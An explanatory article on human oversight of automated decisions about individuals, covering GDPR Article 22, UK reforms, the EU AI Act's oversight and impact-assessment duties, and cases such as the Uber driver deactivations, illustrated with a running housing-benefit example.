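# Human oversight of automated decisions: what the law requires, how it fails, and what that means for fundamental rights

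## Why a human decision-maker is treated as a safeguard for rights

Automated decision-making is the use of software to make or shape decisions about individuals. Public bodies and companies use it to assess benefit claims, sort job applicants, grant credit and estimate whether a suspect will offend again. The software can be a model that learned from past cases or a program that applies fixed eligibility rules without any AI. Laws in many countries allow such systems on condition that a human oversees them. Human oversight here means assigning one or more people to monitor a system and to correct or stop it when needed.

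### A benefit claim, from data to appeal

Suppose a cleaner with irregular shifts applies to her city for housing benefit. The welfare office matches the income and rent she declares with payroll and tax records. These data contain a mistake because a former employer has reported one month's wages twice. Software compares the figures and produces a score, such as the estimated likelihood that she earns too much to qualify. Because the score passes a threshold that someone at the office or its supplier chose long before she applied, the software produces a recommendation to refuse. A caseworker opens the file, sees the recommendation and makes the human decision. The office then sends the cleaner a notice. If she disagrees, she can appeal to the office and then to a court or tribunal, but she still has to pay rent in the meantime.

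The double-counted month enters at the start, and the steps before the caseworker's review are unlikely to remove it. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, discusses a very similar case in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). The EDPS says a welfare eligibility system should detect income records that conflict with the declared income and pass the claim to an official. But it warns against counting on this, because a system can register high uncertainty and still carry on if its designers gave it no way to hand the claim over.

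The city's software is a decision-support system, which gives a score or recommendation to a person who formally makes the decision. If the software had sent the refusal without anyone looking at the file, the refusal would have been a solely automated decision, meaning one made without meaningful human involvement. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's general data protection law, restricts such decisions.

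Much therefore depends on what "meaningful" means. Involvement is meaningful when a person considers the case and has the competence and authority to change the outcome. Review is only nominal when it exists on paper but has little or no chance of changing anything, as when a caseworker clears a file every forty seconds under a manager who disapproves of departures from the recommendation. The EDPS uses a stricter definition, reserving "meaningful" for involvement that improves the quality of decisions. The difference matters because a caseworker can read a file carefully, use full authority to depart from the recommendation, and still get the case wrong.

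Such a departure is an override, and the override rate is the share of the system's outputs that reviewers change. A low rate is hard to interpret on its own, because the software may be good or the reviewers may have stopped checking. One reason they stop is automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output without enough scrutiny, even when other evidence contradicts it. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) distinguishes two resulting errors. In an omission error, the caseworker fails to act because the software raised no alert, and so never asks about a hardship that the records do not show. In a commission error, the caseworker follows wrong advice against the evidence, and refuses the claim although the payslips in the file show the lower income.

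### Deciding, monitoring and reviewing on request

The caseworker in the example decides each claim. In other arrangements, a supervisor might watch automatic decisions and step in when something looks wrong, or an official might reopen a case only when the person affected asks. All three are called human oversight, but they give the cleaner very different protection.

Policy documents often describe human oversight in terms of "loops". In Principle's *Human oversight of AI systems*, a legal commentary on the EU's AI Act, sets out the usual three models. With a human in the loop, the process cannot finish without a person's active participation. With a human on the loop, the process can run by itself while a person monitors it. A human in command decides whether and how to use the system, and need not look at individual outcomes. In the commentary's example of software that sets pay rises,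 the person in command would check that the overall pattern stays within a defined level of parity between employees, but would not analyse anyone's particular rise. That kind of oversight might reveal that a benefits system refuses too many part-time workers, but would probably not detect one cleaner's duplicated wages.

Not every decision should have a human in the loop. *Human Agency and Oversight*, an online guide that restates the definitions of an EU expert group, describes human intervention in every decision cycle as "neither possible nor desirable" in many cases. An office that automates because it has more claims than its staff can handle cannot have them study each one.

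Review on request does not fit the "human in the loop" vocabulary well, because it begins after the automated process has ended. The EDPS considers oversight during operation the most consequential kind because a person can still intervene before the output takes effect. A reviewer who becomes involved after notice of the decision has been given can only correct it.

### What the human is there to do

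Lawmakers expect several things of the human decision-maker. *Better together?* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025) reviewed the literature on oversight and fairness and found three claims about what a human adds: a check on error and bias, someone to hold accountable, and empathy with attention to individual circumstances. Each supports different rights and has its own weakness.

Catching errors and bias is the most familiar of these jobs. Corrêa and colleagues describe police officers who review automated analyses of airline passenger records before deciding whether to investigate a traveller further. The software produces only probabilities, and the officer is supposed to counterbalance its bias. The right most directly at stake is non-discrimination, which Article 21 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights protects. The Charter's data protection rights also apply, since they include the right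 to have wrong personal data corrected. The error threatens the cleaner's entitlement to social assistance, and an error about a suspect can threaten their liberty. The EDPS cites the Harm Assessment Risk Tool, which Durham police in England used from 2017 to sort people into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final decision on custody or rehabilitation.

This first job assumes that people can tell when the software is wrong, which is a strong assumption. Green cites evidence that algorithms make some policy-relevant predictions more accurately and consistently than public servants do. If so, a reviewer who simply substitutes their own judgement will on average make those predictions worse. The reviewer has to identify the cases in which the software fails and leave the rest alone. Corrêa and colleagues acknowledge that overseers may rely too much on the system,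 or lack the time or knowledge to challenge it, but say the extra safeguard still seems preferable, at least from the regulator's point of view.

Judging the individual case is a different task, since a decision can be free of factual error and still be unjust. Corrêa and colleagues give the example of a student who keeps failing assignments. A teacher who talks to the student can discover a learning disability, or siblings who need care at home, and then extend deadlines or change the form of assessment, whereas a fixed standard would penalise the student. The corresponding rights are largely procedural. The right to good administration includes a chance to be heard before an authority takes an adverse measure, and the right to a fair hearing requires a judge who considers the defendant's arguments. Neither right gives much protection if the decision-maker cannot respond to what the person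 says.

But governments often buy these systems to reduce discretion. Green traces the problem to the work of "street-level bureaucrats", the political scientist Michael Lipsky's term for the judges, police officers, teachers and social workers who apply public policy to particular people. They must follow rules so that everyone is treated alike, but they must also respond to each person's situation, and these demands conflict. Software makes decisions more rule-bound. Adding a human restores flexibility, but also the risk of arbitrary or prejudiced treatment that made the software attractive. A caseworker who is supposed to correct bias in the software's output may therefore introduce bias into the final decision.

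The human's remaining job is to be answerable for the decision. Software has no legal personality, so it cannot compensate a victim, and the threat of liability does not deter it. Corrêa and colleagues argue that a human overseer makes it easier to assign responsibility for an unfair outcome. This matters for the right to an effective remedy, because the cleaner needs someone who can give reasons for the refusal and a body that a court can order to pay. It is less clear that she needs an individual caseworker for this. A city can be liable for a decision that none of its employees took, so the argument is stronger for requiring a responsible institution than for requiring a person on every file. But Green warns that oversight rules let vendors and agencies shift the blame for a faulty system onto the low-level staff who operate it.

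Some defenders of oversight also give a reason that does not depend on better outcomes. In Principle traces the AI Act's oversight rules to respect for human autonomy, the idea that people should remain the final arbiters of how these systems are used. Corrêa and colleagues point out that the Act's article on human oversight gives a more practical aim, which is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. If being judged by a machine is itself an affront to dignity, a human decision has value even when it is no more accurate. But oversight meant to reduce risk has to work, and we need evidence to know whether it does.

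### From a French scandal to European guidelines

Worries of both kinds are about fifty years old. In early 1974 the French press and public reacted angrily to SAFARI, a government project to use one identifier for each person across all public files. The prime minister forbade departments to connect further files without permission, and the government set up a commission to study computing and civil liberties. The Commission Informatique et libertés (1975) found few actual infringements but worried about what would come later. It began with the saying that computers do not make mistakes, and it found that reputation worrying. The commission observed that a computer shows no surprise at bad data or a tendentious inference, yet its results carry authority, and the people who use it generally have an interest in invoking that authority. This is close to a description of automation bias, but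 it adds a motive that later definitions tend to leave out. The commission wanted people to use computers to inform and prepare decisions, and to exercise real judgement before deciding, except where decisions had to be automatic.

The data protection law of 1978 turned this advice into a prohibition. Under its Article 2, as it appears in a bill from the Sénat, the upper house of the French parliament, an administrative or private decision that assessed human conduct could not be based solely on an automated profile, and a court decision could not be based on one at all. Djeffal (2020), in *The Normative Potential of the European Rule on Automated Decisions*, interprets the rule for courts as banning even decision-support systems. Djeffal also quotes the parliamentary report on the bill, which conceded that human decisions are "fallible" but warned of a "flight from responsibility in the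 face of the computer". The rule for courts stayed in the law under a different article number. A ministerial answer published by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house, cites it as Article 47 and calls it the main guarantee against fully algorithmic justice.

Few countries copied France until the European Commission took up the idea in its 1990 proposal for a data protection directive. *Minding the machine* (Bygrave, 2000) quotes the two concerns the Commission gave as its reasons. One was that institutions would make decisions about people based on their "data shadow" and so deprive them of any influence on the outcome. The other, from 1992, was that a human decision-maker might attach "too much weight" to a result that looked objective, and so abdicate responsibility.

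The result was Article 15 of the 1995 Data Protection Directive. It gave people a right not to be subject to decisions based *solely* on automated processing meant to evaluate personal aspects such as creditworthiness, reliability or performance at work. The right applied only to decisions that had legal or other significant effects on them. There were exceptions for certain contracts and for decisions that a statute authorised with safeguards. Djeffal describes the change from the French model as a move from a general prohibition to a more nuanced rule.

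The rule only partly fitted the Commission's reasons. An official who gives a computer's result too much weight is still a human in the process, so a decision that official signs does not look solely automated. Bygrave tried to close this gap by interpreting "solely" to include decisions that formally belong to a person, if nobody actively assessed the computer's result before the decision became final. Even so, Bygrave thought a successful objection obliged the organisation only to review its criteria critically, not to change them.

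By 2019 the emphasis had moved from the individual's right to the design of the system. On 8 April 2019, a panel of independent experts convened by the European Commission issued guidelines on the ethics of AI (Ó Fathaigh, 2019, *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*). The Commission lists seven requirements from the guidelines, the first of which is "human agency and oversight". This requirement applies to AI systems in general, including those that only advise. The GDPR had already replaced the directive by 2019, and the AI Act added its own oversight duties in 2024.

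### Four ways past the safeguard

Oversight rules thus rest on the prediction that a person placed in the sequence will have a real chance of preventing or correcting a violation of rights. Green found that policymakers justify the rules by appealing to human rights and dignity but rarely cite evidence that oversight advances either. The central question about human oversight is whether, and under what conditions, the prediction holds. The cleaner's claim shows four ways it can fail.

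The rule may not apply, because the city could say that its software only advises and that the caseworker decides. Green notes that public bodies typically already have a human make the final decision in high-stakes cases, so a law limited to solely automated decisions does not cover many of the most controversial systems.

The caseworker may open the file and approve the refusal without looking at the payslips, because of automation bias, lack of time or lack of authority. The record then shows a human decision, although the software in effect made it.

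The city's own procedure may require a caseworker to compare the records with the payslips before any refusal, but a busy office may skip this check and send the notice anyway. The rule applies in such a case, and a proper review might well have caught the error.

The review may also come too late. If the cleaner can reach a human only by appealing, she has to know that she can appeal, and manage to do so, after the refusal has already taken effect. Green points out that many people have neither the means nor the knowledge to appeal, and that remedies can be slow. The appeal can also be nominal if the official who handles it looks only at the same score and the same duplicated wages.

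## What the law requires of human oversight

If the caseworker glances at the cleaner's file and approves the refusal, the city may have broken one law and complied with another, because laws on human oversight require different things. Green collected 41 policy documents from around the world: 23 laws and bills, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten documents about risk assessment tools in American criminal justice and child welfare. Twenty of the 41 restrict decisions made by software alone, fourteen require that a person keep discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human input.

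A ban on solely automated decisions, read literally, no longer applies once a caseworker has glanced at the file. The glance also satisfies a rule about discretion, provided the caseworker was free to disagree. Only under a requirement for meaningful input does it matter whether the caseworker exercised that discretion. Newer laws mix these approaches, so the categories in Green's 2022 survey now describe single provisions better than whole statutes.

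### Limits on solely automated decisions

Article 22 of the GDPR, which has applied since May 2018, is the best-known rule on human oversight of automated decisions. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. A refusal of housing benefit, for example, has a legal effect, and the GDPR's preamble gives the example of an online credit application being refused automatically. The rule covers any software, including a program that only applies fixed eligibility criteria.

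The law is usually read as a ban, although its wording suggests a right that someone has to invoke. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, describes current law as a general ban with exceptions. The difference matters most to people who do not know that software decided their case, because a ban protects them even if they do nothing.

Under three exceptions, an organisation may let software decide alone: when the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, when EU or national law authorises it, or when the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. When a law authorises the decision, that law must provide suitable safeguards, but Article 22 does not specify what they must include. A bank's customer is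 therefore guaranteed those three rights, but a benefit claimant may not be. Decisions made by software alone may use sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnic origin, only if the person has explicitly consented or a law permits it for reasons of substantial public interest, and in either case only with safeguards.

Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing. If a person takes a real part in a decision before it is made, Article 22 does not apply, and neither does its right to human intervention. If nobody does, and an exception allows the automated decision, the organisation must provide human intervention afterwards to anyone who asks. Lawyers still dispute what "solely" means, so it is unclear how large a part a person must play to take a decision outside Article 22.

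Many countries have adapted the European rule. According to Green, laws in Argentina, Mauritius, Kenya and South Africa prohibit solely automated decisions by default, while policies in Bahrain, Brazil, Québec and Uganda allow them but require protections for the people concerned. Twelve of the 19 policies Green compares on this point give people a right to have a human review the decision. Within the EU, Austria, Belgium, France and Hungary have widened the restrictions, and a separate directive applies similar restrictions to the police and other criminal law authorities.

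The European rule may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights organisations, objects that the proposal moves Article 22 away from being a prohibition with limited exceptions. The proposal would also let a company treat automation as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made the decision. That would make the contract exception much easier to use, since a human could make almost any of these decisions, though more slowly.

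The governments of the member states seem less keen. EDRi noted in *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that an early compromise text in the Council of the EU, where the governments negotiate, appeared to drop the changes to the structure of Article 22. The Council announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026) that it had agreed its position on 21 October. White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* (2026) that the European Parliament had not yet settled its own position, and that negotiations between the institutions cannot start until it does. The present Article 22 remains the law until those negotiations finish.

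### The British alternative

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. These reverse the default, so an organisation that provides safeguards may now generally let software make a significant decision alone.

Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging this must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling. Article 22B keeps a ban on solely automated decisions that use sensitive data, with exceptions for explicit consent and for certain contracts and legal powers that serve a substantial public interest. The safeguards in Article 22C, in force since 5 February 2026, require the organisation to inform the person about the decision and enable them to make representations, obtain human intervention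 and contest the outcome. Article 22D lets ministers specify by regulation which kinds of involvement count as meaningful and add detail to the safeguards.

If the cleaner lived in Leeds, data protection law would let the council refuse her claim using software alone, without her consent or a statute specifically authorising automation. The council would have to tell her about the decision and provide human intervention if she asked for it. The stricter rule would apply if the software also used information about a disability.

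The British text establishes more clearly than the GDPR that decisions are still solely automated when a caseworker approves every refusal without reading it. But this now matters less, because most solely automated decisions are lawful anyway. The cleaner would gain a firmer right to human review after a refusal, but the council would no longer be under most of the legal pressure to provide that review beforehand.

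### Rules that leave the decision to a human

A lawmaker who does not trust software to decide alone can reserve the decision for a person. Of the fourteen documents in Green's survey that emphasise human discretion, only one is legislation. Three are guidance, and the other ten concern risk assessment tools that had already attracted public criticism. Northpointe, the developer of COMPAS, a tool that estimates whether a defendant will be arrested again, acknowledged that its scores could be wrong and wrote that staff should override them where appropriate. The supreme courts of Indiana and Wisconsin similarly accepted risk scores in sentencing because the judge remained free to decide how much weight to give them.

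The judge's discretion is a reason to permit the tool here. It gives the defendant no new right and does not require the judge to treat the score in any particular way, so a judge can exercise discretion by following every score or by ignoring them all.

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making goes further for federal agencies, which must assess a system's likely impact before they use it. The degree of human involvement depends on the result. In the 2021 wording that Green quotes, decisions with a "high" or "very high" impact require specific points for human intervention during the process, and "the final decision must be made by a human". Low-impact decisions can be made without a human. The directive therefore covers many decision-support systems that Article 22 does not, but the human who makes the final decision may still merely confirm the system's recommendation.

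The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 applies the same idea to people who find work through apps, such as couriers and drivers. A human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account or contract, or any decision that does equivalent harm. Platforms must also employ enough people to oversee their automated systems and give them the competence, training and authority to override decisions. Platforms may not dismiss or discipline these overseers for doing that job. This protection is unusual and sensible, since a company may resent employees who regularly overrule its software.

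Platforms must also evaluate the effects of their systems at least every two years and involve workers' representatives in the evaluation. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. A directive does not by itself impose duties on a private company, so a suspended courier in a country that missed the deadline has to rely on the GDPR and existing employment law.

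In October 2025 California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 7, a bill that would have forbidden employers to rely solely on an automated system when disciplining or dismissing a worker. On 30 September 2026 he signed SB 947, a later bill on automated decisions at work.

International law is much less specific. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. Parties must adopt transparency and oversight requirements suited to the context and risks, and ensure procedural safeguards for people when an AI system significantly affects their human rights. The convention does not require that a human make any particular decision. It binds only those that ratify it, and it needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe members, to enter into force.

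### From "meaningful" input to the AI Act's design duties

Seven documents in Green's survey call for "meaningful" input, a requirement meant to rule out token review. A Washington State law, for example, allows public agencies to use facial recognition for high-impact decisions only with meaningful human review. None of the seven defines the term precisely, but Green finds three common elements. Reviewers must be able to disagree with the system, they must understand how it works, and they must weigh its recommendation against all other relevant information.

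Green counts the Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act among these documents. The final Act tries to turn the general demand into duties for two kinds of organisation, providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses the system under its own authority. Both definitions appear in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up edition of the Act. In the cleaner's case, the software company is the provider and the city is the deployer, though a city that built the software itself would be both.

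The Act is narrower than the GDPR in that it covers only AI systems, which it defines as systems that infer from their input how to generate outputs. A program that just applies fixed rules written by people can therefore fall outside it. But the Act is wider in that it applies whether the software decides alone or only advises. Its oversight duties apply to high-risk AI systems, which are those subject to the Act's strictest duties short of a ban. Many of these are stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education, migration and access to essential services. Others are built into regulated products, such as medical devices. A provider can claim an exemption for a stand-alone system that poses no significant risk.

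The first paragraph of Article 14, the central provision, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use (European Commission, online *Article 14*, incorporating amendments up to 27 July 2026). A good test before launch is therefore not enough. The design must include suitable interface tools, which for a benefits system might mean a screen that shows the payslips next to the score. The paragraph does not require a person to approve every output, so a supervisor who watches a stream of automatic decisions could satisfy it if the supervision is effective.

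Under the second paragraph, the risks oversight should reduce include those from misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee. A provider that knows busy offices will approve refusals in bulk can hardly ignore that risk just because its manual advises against the practice. The paragraph gives particular weight to risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data quality and accuracy, so human oversight is not a substitute for fixing the software.

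Under the third paragraph, oversight measures must match the system's risks, its autonomy and its context of use. The provider must identify these measures before the system goes on the market. It can build a measure into the system, such as a block on any refusal while the payroll data and the declared income disagree. It can also specify a measure for the deployer to carry out, such as a second official's check on every refusal. This puts a good deal of trust in a company that may know little about how a particular welfare office works.

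The fourth paragraph lists what the system must enable its overseers to do:

- They must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor its operation, so that they can detect and deal with anomalies. The caseworker should know, for example, that the software can count the same wages twice.
- They must be able to remain aware of automation bias. The Act uses that term and considers the problem especially relevant to systems that give recommendations to human decision-makers.
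- They must be able to interpret the output correctly. A score of 80 could mean an 80% probability that the cleaner earns too much, or only that her claim looks more doubtful than 80% of the others.
- They must be able to decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or to disregard, override or reverse its output.
- They must be able to intervene in its operation or bring it to a safe halt, with a "stop" button or a similar procedure. If a faulty payroll feed has duplicated wages in hundreds of files, correcting one claim at a time will not do.

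Article 14 is probably the most detailed general statement in law of what an overseer needs, but it is mostly a duty to make oversight possible. The provider has to enable these things only "as appropriate and proportionate", and nothing in the paragraph obliges the overseer to look at the payslips. Its treatment of automation bias is especially modest. A warning on the screen might meet the requirement without changing any decisions, because people can know that they tend to trust a machine too much and still do it. A stricter fifth paragraph covers systems that identify people remotely from biometric data and, with exceptions, requires two people to confirm each identification.

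### What the Act asks of the deployer

A provider can supply an excellent override button, but it won't help if the deployer's staff are afraid to press it. The Act addresses this by requiring deployers to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support", according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. Without authority, the caseworker could recognise the duplicated month and still be unable to approve the claim.

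The article mentions neither time nor workload. "Necessary support" arguably includes enough time to read a file, and a court may agree, but the text does not settle it. It also leaves deployers free to organise their own resources when they carry out the provider's measures. The Act is least specific about the conditions for oversight that deployers control. The law firm DLA Piper points out in *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026) that deployers control many such conditions, including how much time reviewers have and how managers measure their productivity.

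Several other duties in Article 26 support the overseer. If the city controls the input data, it must ensure they are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. It must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the supervisory authority. It must also report any serious incident immediately. Under the Act, such incidents include malfunctions that lead to a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, so a discriminatory pattern of refusals could qualify even if nobody was physically hurt.

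The deployer also has to tell people that it uses a high-risk system to make or assist decisions about them. Otherwise, the cleaner would have little reason to suspect that software recommended her refusal. Employers must inform workers and their representatives before they use such a system at work. For searches of recorded images, such as matching a suspect's face against CCTV footage, the article also bars police from relying solely on the system's output to make a decision that has adverse legal effects on someone.

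Before they start using a high-risk system, some deployers must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment. Article 27 requires this of public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI to assess creditworthiness or to assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance. Recital 96 gives education, health care, social services and housing as examples of these public services. Systems that manage critical infrastructure are exempt. The city has to carry out an assessment, but an ordinary company that uses a high-risk system to sort job applicants does not, even though a rejected applicant may lose as much as a rejected borrower.

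The European Commission's *Article 27* divides the assessment into six parts. The deployer describes the process in which it will use the system, how long and how often it will use it, who is likely to be affected, and what specific harms they could suffer. It also describes how it will implement human oversight and what it will do if the risks materialise, including how it will handle complaints. The deployer must notify the supervisory authority of the results and update the assessment when something changes. In similar cases, it may reuse an existing assessment, including one by the provider.

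An honest assessment by the cleaner's city would have to identify people with irregular shifts as a group at particular risk of wrong income calculations and explain how a caseworker would catch such errors. But the article requires a description of the oversight measures but no evidence that they work, so a city could describe its review procedure accurately without ever testing whether reviewers notice a duplicated month.

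*Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act* argues that Article 27 sets only a minimum standard, so member states may subject public-sector deployers to more rigorous scrutiny. The paper contrasts this with the duties of providers, which the Act fully harmonises so that systems can circulate freely across the EU. If this reading is right, a member state could require its cities to test their human reviewers, but could not add its own design rules for the software.

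### The postponement to 2027 and 2028

None of the high-risk duties in Articles 14, 26 and 27 applies yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but shortly before that date the EU postponed them through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. Article 27, which requires impact assessments, covers only stand-alone systems, so it will apply from the 2027 date.

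According to the regulation, the delay was needed because the technical standards that providers need were late, as was the creation of national supervisory authorities. The Commission had proposed to link the start date to the availability of standards and other compliance tools, but the Council and the Parliament preferred fixed dates (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). Fixed dates are better for the people the rules protect, because another late standard will not automatically postpone their rights again.

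If a high-risk system is already on the market or in service when the duties start, the Act applies to it only once its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest, but private deployers have no such deadline. A lender could put a credit model into service in November 2027 and use it for years outside these rules, as long as nobody significantly changed its design. The provider may even keep selling new copies of the same model. Cuatrecasas notes that a single unit lawfully on the market before the start date is enough for the model to qualify.

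| Rule | Who must act | What they must do | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Any organisation that takes significant decisions about people | Avoid solely automated decisions unless an exception applies, and provide safeguards if one does | Since May 2018 |
| UK, Articles 22A to 22D | Organisations subject to UK data protection law | Inform people about solely automated decisions, hear them, and provide human intervention and a way to contest | Safeguards in force since 5 February 2026 |
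| Platform Work Directive | Digital labour platforms | Have a human decide on suspension and termination, and protect overseers from reprisals | National laws due by 2 December 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 4 | Providers and deployers of any AI system | Support the AI literacy of their staff | Since February 2025, in weaker form since July 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Design systems that people can understand, override and stop | 2 December 2027 (stand-alone) or 2 August 2028 (in products) |
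| AI Act, Article 26 | Deployers of high-risk AI systems | Assign competent, trained overseers with authority and support, and monitor the system | The same two dates |
| AI Act, Article 27 | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and some lenders and insurers | Assess the impact on fundamental rights before first use | 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 111 | Providers and deployers of older high-risk systems for public authorities | Bring unchanged systems into line with the Act | By 2 August 2030 |

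### What applies in the meantime

Some parts of the AI Act are already in force, including Article 5, which bans certain uses of AI outright. One banned use is predicting that a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. Here too, whether a system is permitted depends on human involvement, because the ban does not cover software that supports a human assessment already based on objective facts about a crime.

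The Act's training duty also applies now, but it has been weakened. Article 4 originally required providers and deployers to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy, meaning the skills and knowledge to use AI in an informed way. Since July 2026 they need only take measures to support the development of AI literacy, and the amended text adds that they do not have to guarantee any specific level for any individual. The Commission had wanted to drop the obligation on companies and public bodies, and Cuatrecasas credits the Parliament with keeping it. A short online course might be enough to satisfy Article 4, whereas Article 26 will eventually require overseers to have the training their task needs.

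Most of the remaining safeguards come from data protection law. The AI Act leaves the GDPR unaffected, so the delay does not suspend Article 22 or any other data protection right. The cleaner can demand that the city correct the duplicated month, whether software or a caseworker refused her claim. The city must also assess the consequences of processing people's data before it uses a system likely to create a high risk for their rights. The cleaner keeps her right to appeal under national administrative law. Workers may have further protection, because the AI Act lets member states keep or introduce rules on employers' use of AI that are more favourable to workers.

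Most of these rights help the cleaner only after the refusal has been sent. EU law currently relies mainly on Article 22 to have a person catch the error before then, but the caseworker's approval alone may mean that Article 22 doesn't apply.

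## How a decision can fall outside the rules on automated decisions

Article 22 of the GDPR covers only "solely" automated decisions, so a city can try to avoid it by having a caseworker click "approve" on each refusal of housing benefit. The click takes a few seconds, and the city then doesn't need to find a law that authorises automation. The rule therefore encourages organisations to add a person to the process without encouraging them to let that person change the decision.

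The people affected can end up worse off than if the software had openly decided alone. If a bank employee signs each automated loan refusal, and the signature counts as human involvement, the rejected customer loses the right to a human review afterwards and may get nothing in return.

### The token-gesture test

In October 2017, before the GDPR applied, the Article 29 Working Party, then the joint advisory body of the EU's data protection authorities, issued guidelines on automated decisions. The legal scholars Ferrari Zumbini and Monaco explain in *Automated Decisions in Public Administration Processes* that a "token gesture" of human involvement does not take a decision outside Article 22. Under the guidelines, the person involved should have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. Someone who routinely applies the software's profiles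 without any real influence on the result does not count. The guidelines do not bind courts, but regulators across Europe still use them.

Britain has since put the idea into statute with the phrase "no meaningful human involvement", and the same words now appear in *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), the parallel provisions for law enforcement. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from the British data protection regulator, gives the most detailed version of the test. The reviewer must look at the decision while a review can still affect it, and must take into account the data behind it. The reviewer must also have the discretion and authority to alter the decision, and enough training to understand the system's logic and limitations. These requirements apply each time the organisation makes a decision about a person.

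Under that last condition, the common practice of checking only a sample of decisions is not enough. If a supervisor checks one refusal in twenty, the other nineteen are solely automated. A decision is also still solely automated if a person only designed the system or typed in the data. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* distinguishes human involvement, which comes before a decision, from human intervention, which comes afterwards when someone asks for it. An organisation cannot use later intervention to show that a person was involved in the original decision.

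The caseworker who clears a file every forty seconds would fail this test if someone could prove the speed. The ICO wants organisations to record how the human took part, which should help. But its example of meaningful involvement is undemanding. A manager warns an employee about lateness after reviewing data from an automated clocking-in system. The example does not include asking the employee for an explanation or checking whether the clock was right. An employer could easily conclude that reviewing the software's output is enough.

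The draft also narrows the word "decision". If software applies a simple rule that a person has already set, the ICO treats the person as having made the decision. Its low-stakes example is a business that accepts only certain payment cards. But a program that refuses benefit to everyone whose recorded income exceeds a fixed limit works in much the same way, and a council could argue that a human made the decision when setting the limit, years before the cleaner applied. This is hard to reconcile with the ICO's view that designing a system is too remote from individual cases to count as involvement. The guidance does treat a benefits system that profiles claimants as making decisions, so the doubt concerns simpler programs.

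The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) states that the guidance is under consultation and will inform a statutory code of practice. The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), published on 13 November, still listed the regulator's guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming.

### What employers thought they were doing

Organisations can avoid the rules without meaning to. The ICO gathered evidence from more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 for its report *Recruitment rewired*. DLA Piper's *UK ICO report on automated decision-making in recruitment* (2026) summarises the main finding, which is that most of the employers thought their tools only supported decisions, but the evidence showed employers using them to make solely automated decisions.

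Suppose software ranks 400 job applicants and a recruiter carefully reads the top 30 applications. The recruiter has exercised judgement about those 30 people, but the ranking alone decided the outcome for the other 370. The employer can still truthfully say that a human chose whom to hire.

An employer that mistakes its automated decisions for decision support will not tell rejected applicants about an automated decision or offer them a human review. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* quotes the ICO, which concluded from its evidence that employers needed more safeguards than they seemed to have. The employers had volunteered to talk, so they are not a representative sample. A company that knew it was breaking the rules would have been unlikely to volunteer, so the true position could well be worse.

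### The reviewers in Kraków

Uber deactivated the accounts of several drivers after its systems flagged signs of fraud. The company said that employees of a specialist risk team in Kraków had examined the cases and made the decisions, and a lower court accepted this in 2021. On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed. It considered the human involvement not much more than a symbolic act. The employees had decided from a distance, and the drivers had not been able to give their side beforehand.

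On the same day, the court ordered Ola, another ride-hailing company, to explain how it used drivers' earnings profiles and "fraud probability scores" in automated decisions about allocating work.

Both companies faced demands for information. One provision gives people a right to ask for meaningful information about the logic involved in a decision, but only if the decision was solely automated. To show that it was, drivers need to know what the reviewers did, and only the company knows that. The court eased this problem by expecting Uber to substantiate its account. If the court had accepted the company's description of its procedure on trust, the drivers would have been very unlikely to win.

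### The fine of August 2026

The Dutch Data Protection Authority later fined Uber for a more basic failing. The penalty of €824.99 million, in a decision dated 17 August 2026, was the second-largest yet under the GDPR (Sterling, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, Reuters). The case covered conduct between 2018 and 2022 and began with a complaint to the CNIL, the French data protection authority, from a human rights group representing more than 170 drivers. The Dutch authority took it over because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands.

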